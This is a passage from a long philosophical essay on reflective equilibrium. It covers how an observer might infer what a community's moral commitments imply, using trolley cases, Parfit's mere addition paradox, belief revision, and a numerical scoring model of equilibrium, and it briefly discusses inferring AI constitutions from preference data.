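Two systems can also agree about every case and differ only in how they explain their verdicts. Philosophers can produce such pairs by consequentializing, which means rewriting a duty-based theory as a theory about promoting good outcomes. Jamie Dreier explained how to do this in 1993, as Baumann recounts in *Going Algorithmic*. Whatever the duty-based theory treats as relevant about an act counts as part of the act's consequences. If breaking a promise is wrong, for example, then the fact that someone has broken one counts as a bad feature of the outcome.

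The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* applies the recipe to the view that acts are right if they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. The rewritten theory ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which the agent breaks them, and requires people to bring about an outcome that no available alternative outranks. Both theories forbid lying, the original because God wills us not to lie and the rewritten one because lying leads to a lower-ranked outcome.

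The ranking of outcomes usually has to differ from one agent to another. Most people think that Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But if broken promises are equally bad no matter who breaks them, two are worse than one, and Abe ought to break his. Consequentializers avoid this by ranking outcomes from Abe's point of view, so that his broken promise is worse than the other two together.

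The use principle can have a counterpart of this kind. We need two rankings, a device that consequentializers employ when they want to leave an agent free to choose:

- *Deaths.* Fewer deaths are better, but every outcome in which the agent has used a person ranks below every outcome in which the agent has not.
- *The agent's record.* The fewer deaths the agent has caused, the better.

An agent may choose any option unless some alternative is at least as good in both rankings and better in one. In s2, diverting the trolley is better on deaths and doing nothing is better on the agent's record, so the bystander may do either. In s3, pushing the man is worse in both rankings, so it is forbidden. The counterpart also matches the use principle's verdicts in the flood, Loop and Hospital cases.

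Philosophers disagree about whether the method works for every plausible theory. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* lists Dreier, Peterson and Portmore among those who think it does, and Brown among those who deny it. Philosophers also disagree about whether the result is a rival to the original theory. Some have concluded that if every theory has a counterpart based on outcomes, every theory was already based on outcomes. Brown objects that building a counterpart doesn't change the original theory, just as building a blue replica of your red house next door doesn't make your house blue.

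Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, counts two moral theories as identical only if they require the same acts for the same reasons. By that test, the use principle and its counterpart are different. But he adds in a footnote that opposed reasons would presumably lead to different verdicts in some possible situation. If they never did, he says, we would have excellent grounds for treating the theories as one theory in two terminologies. Baumann disagrees, arguing that moral theories are partly meant to explain why acts are right.

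### When only the verdicts matter

Someone who only wants to know whether the engineer may open the gate can ignore this dispute. Baumann agrees that treating theories as mechanisms for producing verdicts is "perfectly valid" when we only want to compare their verdicts. But even someone who only wants a verdict should look at the explanations in three situations.

Rival systems may agree only about the cases that people have considered so far. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann contrasts consequentializing, which rewrites a theory as one about outcomes, with the reverse procedure, which rewrites a theory about outcomes as a set of duties. Consequentializing copies everything the original theory treats as relevant, so the new version still agrees with the original when a new kind of case arises. The reverse procedure copies only verdicts, starting with a list of acts to do and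 avoid. Even after someone has organised the list into general duties, these may give a different verdict on a new case or none at all.

Explanations also matter when factual beliefs change. The encyclopedia compares two people who both think we must maximise pleasure, one because God is good and therefore wills it, and the other because it produces the best outcome. They will agree about every act as long as the believer still thinks God wills it. If a community's religious beliefs are changing, an observer who wants to predict what its commitments will imply in twenty years needs to know which explanation its members accept.

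Finally, the classes "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" may leave out something the person wants to know. Michael Walzer imagined a president who has to decide whether to torture a captured terrorist to prevent a series of attacks. Some philosophers think the president must do it but will still have done wrong. Others think that if the president must do it, it cannot be wrong. The two groups agree about what the president should do but may well disagree about whether the president owes anyone an apology.

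### Simplicity and vocabulary

Most people would choose the straight line over the wavy curves because it is simpler. The moral philosopher Shelly Kagan, whom Baumann quotes, calls a moral theory simple if many judgments follow from a few basic principles. By that measure, the use principle seems better than both the redirection principle, which needs an extra clause about rights, and its own counterpart, which needs two rankings.

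But the use principle may be short only because English has a convenient phrase, "as a means," for using people. Thomson suspected that explaining why it is wrong to use a person would also require an appeal to rights. In that case the use principle has the same complication as its rival, even though its wording doesn't mention rights.

Nelson Goodman, whose account of inference underlies reflective equilibrium, showed in the 1950s how general this difficulty is. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to anything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "all emeralds are green" and fits the observations equally well, but it implies that emeralds examined later will be blue.

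The same construction works on moral principles. We can define "zusing" someone as using that person in a case the community has already judged, or redirecting a threat onto that person in a case it has not judged. A rival principle would then be that you may cause one death to prevent several unless you would be zusing the one person. This principle fits s1, s2 and s3 and is as short as the use principle, but it forbids opening the floodgate.

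"Zuse" may look artificial to us because its definition depends on whether the community has judged the case. But our word "use" would look artificial to people who grew up with "zuse" and a partner word, "zedirect", which means redirecting a threat onto someone in a judged case and using someone in an unjudged one. We would have to tell them that "use" means zusing in judged cases and zedirecting in unjudged ones. Any count of clauses or words therefore depends on which vocabulary we start from, and so does any numerical measure built on such a count.

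Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have relied on when drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones. This suits an observer well, because if members of the community say "you were just using her" when they criticise each other over new matters, and nobody says anything like "zuse", that is a fact about the community that an error theorist could accept. This preference rules out the most contrived principles, but it does not decide between use and redirection if the members have ordinary ways of talking about both.

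### Fitting the quirks

Another reason to prefer simple principles is that lists of judgments usually contain mistakes. Suppose an observer has collected 200 judgments, and in one the members forbade a harmless diversion because they misunderstood the question. A system with a special exception for that case would fit the list perfectly, but the exception would give bad guidance about similar cases. Statisticians call this overfitting. A curve flexible enough to pass through every point also follows the measurement errors, and often predicts new points worse than a smoother curve that misses a few.

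Statisticians deal with this by testing a model on data they did not use to build it. The observer could fit principles to 150 of the judgments and check how well they predict the other 50. The test requires no moral opinion about which principles are attractive. But three judgments are too few for such a test, and even 200 would not distinguish the use principle from the redirection principle if none of them resembled Loop or Hospital.

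The observer also has to be careful about which judgments to dismiss as mistakes. If the members forbid diverting trolleys on feast days, this could be a mistake or a taboo that they take very seriously. Dismissing a taboo would make the system neater, but it would then describe the community less accurately.

### Scope and explanatory power

Sayre-McCord gives a reason for caution about preferring principles that cover more cases. He calls a theory coherent, in a demanding sense, if it is consistent, connects all its principles by justification and answers every moral question it recognises. Two different theories of this kind that address the same questions must conflict, either in what they require or in the reasons they give. A complete theory that gets something wrong is therefore incompatible with the correct theory, while a consistent theory with gaps may be compatible with it. Sayre-McCord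 concludes that people should aim for coherence as an ideal but demand only consistency of the theories they use.

His argument concerns moral theories, but it also applies to descriptions of a community, as long as there is a correct description. A principle that implies a verdict on Loop has wider scope than one that doesn't. If nothing in the community's commitments supports that verdict, the wider scope only adds a chance of error.

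At first sight, the use principle offers the better explanation, since many people find it natural that one should not treat a human being as a tool. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why only redirecting threats should be exempt. She defended the exemption because it matched her judgments about cases, including Loop and Hospital. Someone who shares those judgments has to choose between the principle with the better explanation and the one that fits the judgments better.

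When systems agree on every verdict, often they can be compared only by how well they explain those verdicts. Consequentialists say their theories preserve the attractive idea that it is always permissible to do what leads to the best outcome. Critics reply that these theories do so only by ranking an agent's own killings as far worse than anyone else's, which looks like excessive concern for one's own moral cleanliness. They think the victim's dignity better explains why killing is wrong. Baumann knows of no compelling way to compare such advantages.

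Simplicity does not always help us choose either. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three traditions lead to the same principles about which acts are wrong. In the Kantian version, these are the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. In the contractualist version, they are the principles nobody could reasonably reject, and in the consequentialist version, they are the principles that make things go best. Many philosophers dispute parts of Parfit's argument, but if it succeeds, the theories differ only in their fundamental principles, which Baumann judges to be about equally simple.

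The tie-breakers can also conflict, and their importance depends on what the system is for. *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, by Baumberger and Brun, illustrates this with models of how neighbourhoods become segregated. A researcher who wants to understand the basic mechanism needs a simple model that applies to many cities. One who wants to predict segregation in a particular area needs a detailed model, even if it is very complicated. Similarly, an anthropologist comparing fifty communities may reasonably choose a simpler system for the example community than would a judge who has to apply that community's standards to the engineer. If the two systems differ about the flood, the anthropologist and the judge will report different implications of the same commitments, though neither has necessarily made a mistake.

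### Whether any principles fit

So far we have assumed that there are principles to find. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts this. He argues that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If you borrow a book from someone, you normally have a reason to return it. If you then learn that they stole it from a library, you may have no reason to give it back to them. We could add an exception for stolen books, but that exception may have exceptions of its own, and Dancy sees no reason to expect the list to end.

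A finite set of principles can always fit finitely many judgments, because the observer can write each judgment down as a rule. But such a list doesn't cover new cases. The particularist objects that any principles general enough to cover them may eventually fail, however many judgments the observer has collected.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argued that nobody could learn to do this if right acts had nothing in common beyond being right. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied instead that principles can allow for features whose importance varies. For example, a principle could be that borrowing something gives you a reason to return it unless the lender had no right to it.

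These replies make it plausible that the members' judgments follow some pattern, but they do not show that anyone could state it briefly. Dancy can say that people recognise right acts as they recognise family resemblances, without following a rule. The replies also do not show that only one pattern fits. The members may have learned "wrong" from examples as limited as s1, s2 and s3, and different members may have learned to extend it differently. They would discover the difference only when someone described a case like Loop.

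### Principles inferred from preference data

Machine-learning researchers meet the same problem when they try to infer principles from people's choices. In constitutional training, developers train a language model to follow a constitution, which is a list of principles written in ordinary language. A method called Inverse Constitutional AI tries to recover such a list from preference data, in which people have chosen the better of two answers to the same prompt. A language model suggests principles that might explain the choices, and the method scores each principle by how well it predicts the choices overall.

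In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) argue that people's choices between answers don't settle which principles lie behind them. In one of their examples, a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The shorter answer apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks the user to rephrase in English. The longer answer says that it does not understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the longer answer, explaining in writing that the shorter one seemed a little snarky and its request for English seemed dismissive. An observer who saw only the choice might infer instead that answers should be detailed and complete.

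Bell and colleagues therefore use the written reasons as well as the choices. A language model turns each reason into one or more general principles, the method groups similar principles, and the model summarises each group. The method scores each summary by dividing the number of choices it predicts correctly by nine more than the number of choices to which it is relevant. The added nine penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right in all 10 of its relevant cases scores 10/19, or about 0.53, while one that is right in 80 out of 100 scores 80/109, or about 0.73. A smaller number than nine could reverse this order.

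Five of the final ten principles come from these reasons. Choices between ordinary answers seldom reveal what people think about rare dangers, so the other five come from a separate survey in which people described in general terms how AI should behave. When 51 participants compared the new constitution with one inferred from choices alone, 40 preferred the new one for governing AI behaviour in the United States and 10 preferred the old one. This is good evidence that the new constitution is more popular, but weak evidence that written reasons identify the right principles, because the new constitution also drew on the survey and nobody asked the participants which principles the annotators had used.

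Bell and colleagues accept that several constitutions may still explain the data equally well, and they believe that any method of inferring principles from annotations has this limitation. But the reasons people give for their judgments narrow the choice. If members of the example community say that pushing the man is wrong because "you would be using him", this supports the use principle, while "you have no right to shove him" supports the redirection principle. However, different members may give different reasons, as the herders and fishers did about the weaver's daughter, and some may not have had a reason in mind until the observer asked for one.

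## Deciding what to give up when judgments and principles conflict

Asking people for their reasons can also bring a contradiction to light. Suppose the observer asks members of the example community why the judge may not frame an innocent person, and they all reply with the same general claim:

- s4: One must let five people die if saving them requires killing one.

This explains s1 and s3, because both the judge and the bystander on the bridge would have to kill someone to save the five. But the bystander who diverts the trolley also kills someone, so s4 forbids what s2 permits. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, uses the same four sentences as an example. He points out that people could settle the conflict by revising a judgment or adopting another principle, and that this could lead them to different equilibria.

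Either s2 or s4 has to go before the list can usefully imply anything.

### Repair by logic alone

The obvious policy is to give up no more than necessary. Logicians make this precise with the maximal consistent subset, which is a consistent selection from the community's judgments and principles that would become inconsistent if we added back any claim we left out.

The community can repair its list in two ways. It can give up s4 and keep s1, s2 and s3, or give up s2 and keep s1, s3 and s4. Both repairs keep the judgments about the judge and the man on the bridge, but they differ about the flood. Without s4, it remains open whether the engineer may open the gate, because the use, redirection and accepted-risk principles all fit the three judgments. With s4, he must not open it, because he would be killing one person to save five.

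Some conflicts involve more than two claims. For example, any three of the valley's four majority opinions about the weaver's debt are consistent with each other, but adding the fourth makes the set inconsistent.

If n claims conflict only when someone holds all of them, they have exactly n maximal consistent subsets, each formed by leaving out one claim. Each of these subsets is consistent, and it is maximal because putting the missing claim back restores the conflict. A subset that leaves out two or more claims is not maximal, because we could put one back without creating a conflict. The valley's majority opinions therefore have four repairs, and there is no logical reason to prefer any of them.

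Each unrelated pair of contradictory commitments doubles the number of maximal consistent subsets. A community with ten such pairs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these subsets, one for each way of choosing which commitment to keep from every pair.

The repairs also depend on how the observer writes the list. We can divide s4 into two claims, one about killing a person by steering an existing threat onto them and one about killing a person in any other way. Only the first contradicts s2, so an observer who lists them separately can keep s2 and the second claim, which still explains s1 and s3. If the observer lists s4 as a single claim, they have to keep or reject all of it.

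Dividing s4 seems the better choice, since it keeps more of what the members accept. But we could keep part of any principle despite any counterexample this way. Whether we should divide s4 depends on whether the members accept its two halves separately or as a single idea that loses its point when divided.

### Ranking the claims

Belief revision theory studies how to change a set of beliefs when a new one contradicts it. In the best-known version, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, a person accepts the new belief and gives up enough old ones to remove the contradiction. Suppose one of the valley's farmers becomes convinced that the weaver's daughter need not repay. He has to stop believing that the debt still stands, that children take on their parents' duties, or that these two claims together oblige her to pay. To settle which, the theory ranks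 beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how reluctant he is to part with each. Roughly, he gives up the least entrenched of the three.

Logic puts some limits on the ranking. Anyone who keeps s4 has to keep s3, which follows from it, so s3 must be at least as entrenched as s4. But logic doesn't limit how s2 and s4 rank against each other, so the community keeps either its judgment about the bystander (s2) or the principle (s4), depending on which it ranks higher.

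A complete ranking without ties always produces a single repair. We start with the highest claim and work down, accepting each one unless it contradicts those we have already accepted. However, the ranking is an extra input beyond the list of claims the members accept, since two communities could accept the same four claims and rank them differently.

An observer could ask the members which claims they would be most reluctant to give up, but it is not obvious what they should base the ranking on. Gärdenfors tied entrenchment to how useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation, not to how probable it seems. The members might be surer of s2, because they can easily picture the scene, but find s4 more useful because it explains two other judgments. Ranking by confidence would then favour a different repair from ranking by usefulness.

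The philosopher Daniel Bonevac drew on belief revision theory in a 2004 criticism of reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit him with the point that people with limited time have to choose which conflict to deal with first, and that this choice can affect the position they reach.

This can happen even if the ranking stays the same. Thomson describes lethal fumes drifting from a neighbouring building towards a hospital room with five people in it, and thinks that we may deflect them towards a room with one. Suppose the members agree, and are surer of this than of s4, and surer of s4 than of s2. If they compare s2 with s4 first, they give up s2. When they then think about the fumes, they give up s4 as well, so they have lost s2 for the sake of a principle they no longer accept. If they start with the fumes, they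 give up s4 and can keep s2, because nothing they still accept conflicts with it.

They could recover s2 by checking at the end whether anything they gave up would now fit. This is easy with five claims but very hard with hundreds. Beisbart and Brun accept that real people cannot explore every order and do not expect anyone to find general rules for choosing the best one. They reply that every theory of justification has this problem. That is a fair defence of reflective equilibrium as a method of justification, but it does not help two observers who dealt with the conflicts in different orders and report different implications.

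### A conflict that careful wording does not remove

The members of the example community may simply have stated s4 too broadly. But some conflicts remain however carefully people state their views. A famous one is the mere addition paradox, which Derek Parfit set out and named in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

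Suppose we can give each life a number for how good it is, and that any life above zero is worth living. Compare three outcomes:

- A: There are 1,000 people at level 100.
- A+: The same 1,000 people are at level 100, and another 1,000 are at level 40. The two groups do not know about each other, so the inequality involves no injustice.
- B: The same 2,000 people as in A+ are all at level 80.

Many people find each of these claims plausible:

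1. A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living, and this harms nobody.
2. B is better than A+, because the worse-off gain 40 each, the better-off lose only 20 each, and everyone ends up equal.
3. "Better than" is transitive: if one outcome is better than another, and that one is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
4. A is better than B, because everyone in A has a much better life than anyone in B, although fewer people exist.

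These claims cannot all be true. If A is better than B (claim 4) and B is better than A+ (claim 2), then A is better than A+ (claim 3), which contradicts claim 1.

We can escape by giving up any one of the claims, but each escape leads to a different system.

| Claim given up | A system that keeps the other three | How it ranks the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average view: the higher the average level, the better | A (100), then B (80), then A+ (70) |
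| 2 | Best-off view: the higher the level of the best-off, the better | A and A+ (100), then B (80) |
| 3 | Pairwise view: what matters depends on which two outcomes we compare | A above B, B above A+, but A not above A+ |
| 4 | Total view: the higher the sum of all levels, the better | B (160,000), then A+ (140,000), then A (100,000) |

The table also shows that any three of the claims are consistent, since some system satisfies them. The list therefore has exactly four maximal consistent subsets.

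All four systems have consequences that many people dislike. On the average view, adding people at level 90 to A would make things worse, although their lives would be excellent and nobody would suffer. On the best-off view, no gain to the badly off could make up for even a small loss to the best off. On the pairwise view, which resembles a position the philosopher Larry Temkin has explored, we cannot always rank outcomes from best to worst.

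On the total view, B is better than A, and we can repeat the steps that led from A to B. Each round doubles the population and multiplies everyone's level by 0.8. After 20 rounds, there are more than a billion people at a level of about 1.2. On the total view, this is far better than A. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

Several systems may remain even after we choose which claim to give up. Someone who gives up claim 1 could replace the average view with one that adds up how far each life is above or below level 70. This gives A a value of 30,000, B a value of 20,000 and A+ a value of 0, which is the same ranking as the average view gives. But the two views can disagree about other cases. If we add people at level 65 to a population at level 60, the result is better according to the average view, because the average rises, but worse according to the other view,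 because 65 is below 70.

An observer also has to decide whether claim 3 is a commitment at all. Some philosophers think transitivity is part of what "better" means. If so, nobody can give it up without changing the meaning of the word, and only three repairs remain. Few communities have discussed the matter, so the observer may have to settle it for them.

### Trusting principles or trusting cases

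Some philosophers approach such conflicts with a general policy about which kind of claim to trust. Peter Singer, for example, distrusts judgments about particular cases. In 1974 he wrote that these judgments probably derive from "discarded religious systems", "warped views of sex and bodily functions", or customs that groups once needed to survive (quoted in Cath's 2016 handbook chapter *Reflective Equilibrium*). His later argument that evolution explains why people recoil from pushing the man off the bridge supports the same policy.

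Peter Unger argued in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) that people's reactions to cases often depend on morally unimportant features. When he added intermediate options to a choice like the one on the bridge, many people approved of sacrificing a heavy man to save the others. Michael Huemer trusts formal principles most, such as the transitivity of "better than". These principles do not themselves classify anything as good or bad, so he thinks emotion and culture have less influence on our judgments about them, and he accepts the Repugnant Conclusion.

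There is good evidence that judgments about cases can be unstable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

However, principles can be unstable too. In an earlier experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order in which philosophers saw the cases also affected which general principles they later endorsed. Religion and custom can give people bad principles as easily as bad judgments, and Beisbart and Brun point out that Singer himself relies on "rational intuitions" for some basic principles. Huemer's formal principles are less open to this objection, but they do not by themselves imply a verdict about the engineer.

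A policy of trusting principles also leaves open which principle to trust. Someone who trusts s4 will give up s2, while someone who trusts "always save the greater number" will keep s2 and give up s1 and s3.

Frances Kamm and W. D. Ross give more authority to judgments about cases. Kamm starts from detailed judgments about many invented cases and looks for principles that account for them. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics". He thought that giving up a clear conviction because a theory conflicts with it would be like denying that you find something beautiful because a theory of beauty leaves it out. But he also thought that general duties, such as keeping promises, were self-evident, and that people could have only a probable opinion about what to do in a particular case where these duties conflict.

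The best argument for trusting cases is that a principle covers many situations people had not considered when they accepted it. The example community probably had someone like the judge in mind when they accepted s4. If so, s2 reveals a consequence they had overlooked, and they can reasonably withdraw the principle.

A counterexample refutes a principle only if the judgment about the case is right. If a principle explains fifty firm judgments and conflicts with one hesitant one, the hesitant judgment is more likely to be wrong than the principle. Someone who never overrules a judgment also risks overfitting their principles to mistaken judgments.

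Rawls avoided both policies. He held that people have considered judgments "at all levels of generality", from verdicts on particular situations to first principles. On this view s4 can itself be a considered judgment, so there is some reason to keep it. T. M. Scanlon says that reflective equilibrium gives principles and judgments "a level playing field" and treats no class of them as justified or inadmissible in advance. According to Cath, many accounts of the method recommend considering how strongly people hold their initial beliefs and how powerful the principles are. This advice is sensible, but it does not settle which to give up when a firm judgment conflicts with a powerful principle.

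These arguments matter differently to an observer who only wants to describe a community. Singer's argument about evolution may show that s3 is a poor guide to what is right, but it gives the observer no reason to delete s3, because it does not show whether the members accept it. The members might themselves distrust judgments that come from inherited emotion, but that would be a separate fact about them. The evidence about order and wording matters more to the observer. If the members permit the diversion when they hear about the trolley first and forbid it when they hear about the man on the bridge first, they may have no settled commitment about the trolley.

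### Thomson's two answers

Judith Jarvis Thomson defended both repairs at different times. In 1985 she kept s2 and rejected s4, along with Foot's view that killing one is worse than letting five die. In her 2008 paper *Turning the Trolley*, she kept s4 and gave up s2.

Rechnitzer (2022) reconstructs the later argument in *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*. The reconstruction starts from s1, s2, s3 and two further commitments: the driver of a runaway trolley must divert it from five people to one, and duties not to interfere with people outweigh duties to help them. It also includes two principles, s4 and the principle that one must not kill five if one can instead kill one. A driver who didn't divert the trolley would kill the five by running them over, whereas a bystander who didn't divert it would only let them die. The two principles therefore fit every judgment about these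 cases except s2.

Rechnitzer argues that it would have been wrong to drop s2 at this point just to restore consistency. Thomson was confident of s2, which was one of only five commitments. It was also unclear whether the bystander was more like the driver, who must divert the trolley, or more like the person on the bridge, who must not push.

Thomson made progress by considering new cases. She first gave the bystander a third option, diverting the trolley onto himself. She thought he could refuse, because morality does not require such a great sacrifice. But if he refuses, in her view, he may not kill the workman on the side track, because he would be forcing someone else to make the sacrifice for his good deed. Similarly, you may not steal someone's money to give it to Oxfam.

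She then took the third option away again and considered two kinds of bystander:

- *Unwilling.* This bystander would not have sacrificed himself even if he could. Thomson thought he could not decently make the workman pay a price that he would refuse to pay.
- *Willing.* This bystander would have sacrificed himself. But the workman has not agreed to die, and morality does not require him to agree. Since the bystander may let the trolley run on, Thomson thought he should do that instead of killing the workman.

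Every bystander is one or the other, so no bystander may divert the trolley. The driver still must divert it, because otherwise he would kill five people.

Rechnitzer thinks Thomson could now defend giving up s2, which conflicted with several judgments about very similar cases. But Rechnitzer does not think Thomson had reached a reflective equilibrium. Giving up s4 would also have been legitimate, and Thomson had not compared her new position with the alternatives. Her argument also depends heavily on the distinction between killing and letting die, which she did not explain or defend in enough detail.

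Other philosophers reject the argument itself. Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, imagines someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives. He could not decently feel entitled to blacken someone else's toenail for the same purpose, yet he ought to do it. A president who once dodged the draft may likewise be right to introduce one. A person's willingness to suffer reflects his character but does not settle what he may do. Kamm, quoted by Rechnitzer, makes the related point that a country may sometimes draft soldiers even if those who draft them would not volunteer.

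Shaver finds the argument about the willing bystander no better. If the bystander diverts the trolley, a workman dies without his consent, but if the bystander does nothing, five people die. Most people have always known that the workman does not consent, and they still think the bystander may divert the trolley.

Shaver also considers whether Thomson's argument might be rescued by the principle that we may impose a cost on someone only if we would have had a duty to bear it ourselves. He replies that people are more confident that the bystander may divert the trolley than they are in this principle. Thomson used s2 against s4 in much the same way in 1985. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also argues that her later position is mistaken.

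Kamm (2024), discussing Thomson's 2008 paper in a lecture, compares trolley cases to murder mysteries, in which detectives ask who did it and how. Thomson focused mainly on how the agent saves the five in 1985, but gave much more weight to who the agent is in 2008, since the driver and the bystander might move the same trolley onto the same track.

Thomson added new judgments as she changed her mind, so the change does not show that one fixed list of commitments led her to opposite conclusions. But not all the considerations behind it were new. In 1985 she had already noticed that the bystander makes the workman give up his life for a rescue he did not volunteer for. She thought then that this might wrong the workman, but that the bystander could still divert the trolley because it would save five people. In 2008 she gave a similar thought enough weight to conclude that the bystander may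 not divert it. Adding options had also affected her differently from the people Unger asked, who became more willing to sacrifice one person.

An observer who put Thomson's new cases to the example community would have to decide which answers were already among its commitments. Rechnitzer distinguishes judgments that emerge when people think about a new case, and that they could have reached without any system, from judgments they accept only because their current system implies them. If the members say at once that the bystander may not kill the workman to avoid sacrificing himself, they may already have been implicitly committed to this. If they accept it only after someone persuades them of a theory about good deeds, the observer is recording a change in their views.

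### A community's own views about method

Perhaps the members can settle the matter themselves. Suppose they agree that they should give up a general claim when it conflicts with a clear judgment about a case. If they regard the trolley as a clear case, then by that rule they should keep s2 and give up s4. As with the valley's custom about debts, the observer can report this without taking sides, here between Singer and Kamm.

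Beisbart and Brun describe a version of reflective equilibrium that would include such standards. In Catherine Elgin's account, people have to justify their commitments about a subject together with the standards they use to evaluate those commitments.

But views about method can also conflict. Suppose the members say that general claims should prevail over cases. Yet in every dispute they can remember, they kept their verdict on the case and changed the general claim, and they still think they were right. They now have a general claim about method and several particular judgments that contradict it. If general claims should prevail, they should keep this one and conclude that they handled the old disputes badly. If cases should prevail, they should keep those judgments and drop the general claim. Each policy supports itself, so using either to choose between them assumes what we want to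 show.

The members would also have to accept any higher rule for choosing between the policies, and most people have never thought about one. Beisbart and Brun are attracted to the view that people ultimately justify their views about method together with everything else. This avoids an endless series of higher rules. But it puts views about method on the same list as s2 and s4, and the members could repair this longer list in more than one way.

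The observer could describe the contradiction to the members and see which claim they drop. Their answer might be clear, but it would show what they accept after the conversation. If they drop s2 when the observer mentions the judge first but s4 when the fumes come first, their earlier commitments probably did not settle the question.

Knight argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to human judgment. Someone working out their own moral view must at some point decide which claim they find more credible, and that decision can end the regress. An observer cannot end it this way, because the deciding judgment would be the observer's and not the community's.

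For the observer, the regress stops where the members agree on a way of resolving conflicts and follow it in practice. If a community has an old and undisputed custom of deciding by general rules, the regress could stop almost at once. In other communities, the members' views about method may not settle the conflict between s2 and s4. An observer who still wants a single verdict on the flood then has to use a policy from outside the community, and should say which one.

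## Scoring whole systems and testing whether one comes out best

An observer can score each finished system on how well it orders the community's commitments as a whole, instead of settling conflicts one at a time. If one system scored higher than all the others, it would be the obvious candidate for what the commitments imply in the looser sense.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) worked out a score of this kind in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. Critics had complained that reflective equilibrium was too vague to assess, so the paper describes it precisely enough for a computer to carry out.

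### How the score works

The observer begins with a *sentence pool*, which contains every sentence relevant to the topic together with its negation. The observer then lists the arguments that connect these sentences, for example that a general claim implies a certain judgment. The pool and the arguments stay fixed from then on.

The commitments, C, are the sentences the community accepts. They may leave some questions open and may conflict in ways nobody has noticed, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. The theory, T, is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. Any sentence in the pool can be a principle, even a judgment about a single case. The theory's content is everything that follows from its principles, including the principles themselves.

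Three measures make up the score. In each formula, N is the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its negation as one.

- *Account* measures how closely the theory's content matches the current commitments. There is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and of 0.3 for each sentence that it implies but on which the commitments are silent. If the penalties add up to a, account is 1 − (a/N)².
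- *Systematicity* is higher when few principles imply many sentences. If p principles have a content of m sentences, systematicity is 1 − ((p − 1)/m)². A theory with one principle therefore always gets 1. An empty theory gets 0.
- *Faithfulness* measures how much survives of the commitments the community started with. If it has dropped or denied f of them, faithfulness is 1 − (f/N)². New commitments cost nothing.

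The total score is

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness,

where the three weights are not negative and add up to 1. Because of the squares, small failures cost little and further ones cost more. In a pool of four sentences, giving up one starting commitment lowers faithfulness by 1/16, and giving up a second lowers it by another 3/16.

A combination of theory and commitments is a *global optimum* if no other combination scores higher. If its commitments also exactly match the theory's content, Beisbart and colleagues call it a *full equilibrium*. A finite pool always has at least one global optimum, but it may have several.

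### Scoring the trolley judgments by hand

Freivogel applies the model to a pool small enough to work through by hand. It contains the example community's three judgments, s1, s2 and s3, and a principle against killing one person to save five, s4. The principle implies s1 and s3 but contradicts s2. The community starts with the three judgments and has no view about s4.

Suppose the members adopt s4 as their only principle and accept everything that follows from it. Their commitments then match the theory exactly, so account is 1. Systematicity is also 1 because the theory has only one principle. They have reversed one starting commitment, s2, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375.

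They could instead keep all three judgments and use them as their principles. Since s2 rules out s4, the theory's content is s1, s2, s3 and the denial of s4. If the members accept all of this, account is 1 again, and faithfulness is 1 because they have given nothing up. But three principles now imply only four sentences, so systematicity is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75.

| | System built on s4 | System keeping s1, s2 and s3 |
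|---|---|---|
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.9375 | 1 |
| Score at weights (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | 0.994 | 0.913 |
| Score at weights (0.60, 0.05, 0.35) | 0.978 | 0.988 |

The weights are listed in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. The system built on s4 scores highest under the first weighting, and it implies that the engineer must not open the floodgate. Under the second weighting, the other system scores highest, and it implies nothing about the flood.

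The system built on s4 loses a sixteenth of αF, and its rival loses a quarter of αS. Keeping the three judgments therefore scores higher whenever αF is more than four times αS. That threshold has no moral significance, since it would be two if the formulas did not square the penalties. If a community cares three times as much about loyalty to its starting commitments as about systematicity, which system wins would depend on whether the observer squares the penalties.

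### Who chooses the weights

Beisbart and colleagues consider several views about where the weights should come from. Reflective equilibrium might itself require particular weights, the right weights might depend on the topic, or people might be free to set their own. They point out that if people set their own weights, the method gives little specific advice, and someone could later find weights to fit almost any change of mind.

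An observer could try to learn the weights from the community's past. If its members have often given up firm judgments to get a tidier rule, they probably care a lot about systematicity. But this evidence would have to be very good to show whether the ratio in the trolley example is three or five.

Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several weightings have the same global optima, so does every weighting that is an average of them. An observer who is sure only that the weights lie within a certain triangle can therefore check its three corners. If the same system is the only optimum at all three, the exact weights don't matter. If the optima differ between corners, the observer needs a reason to prefer some weights to others, and the commitments may not provide one.

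### What goes into the pool

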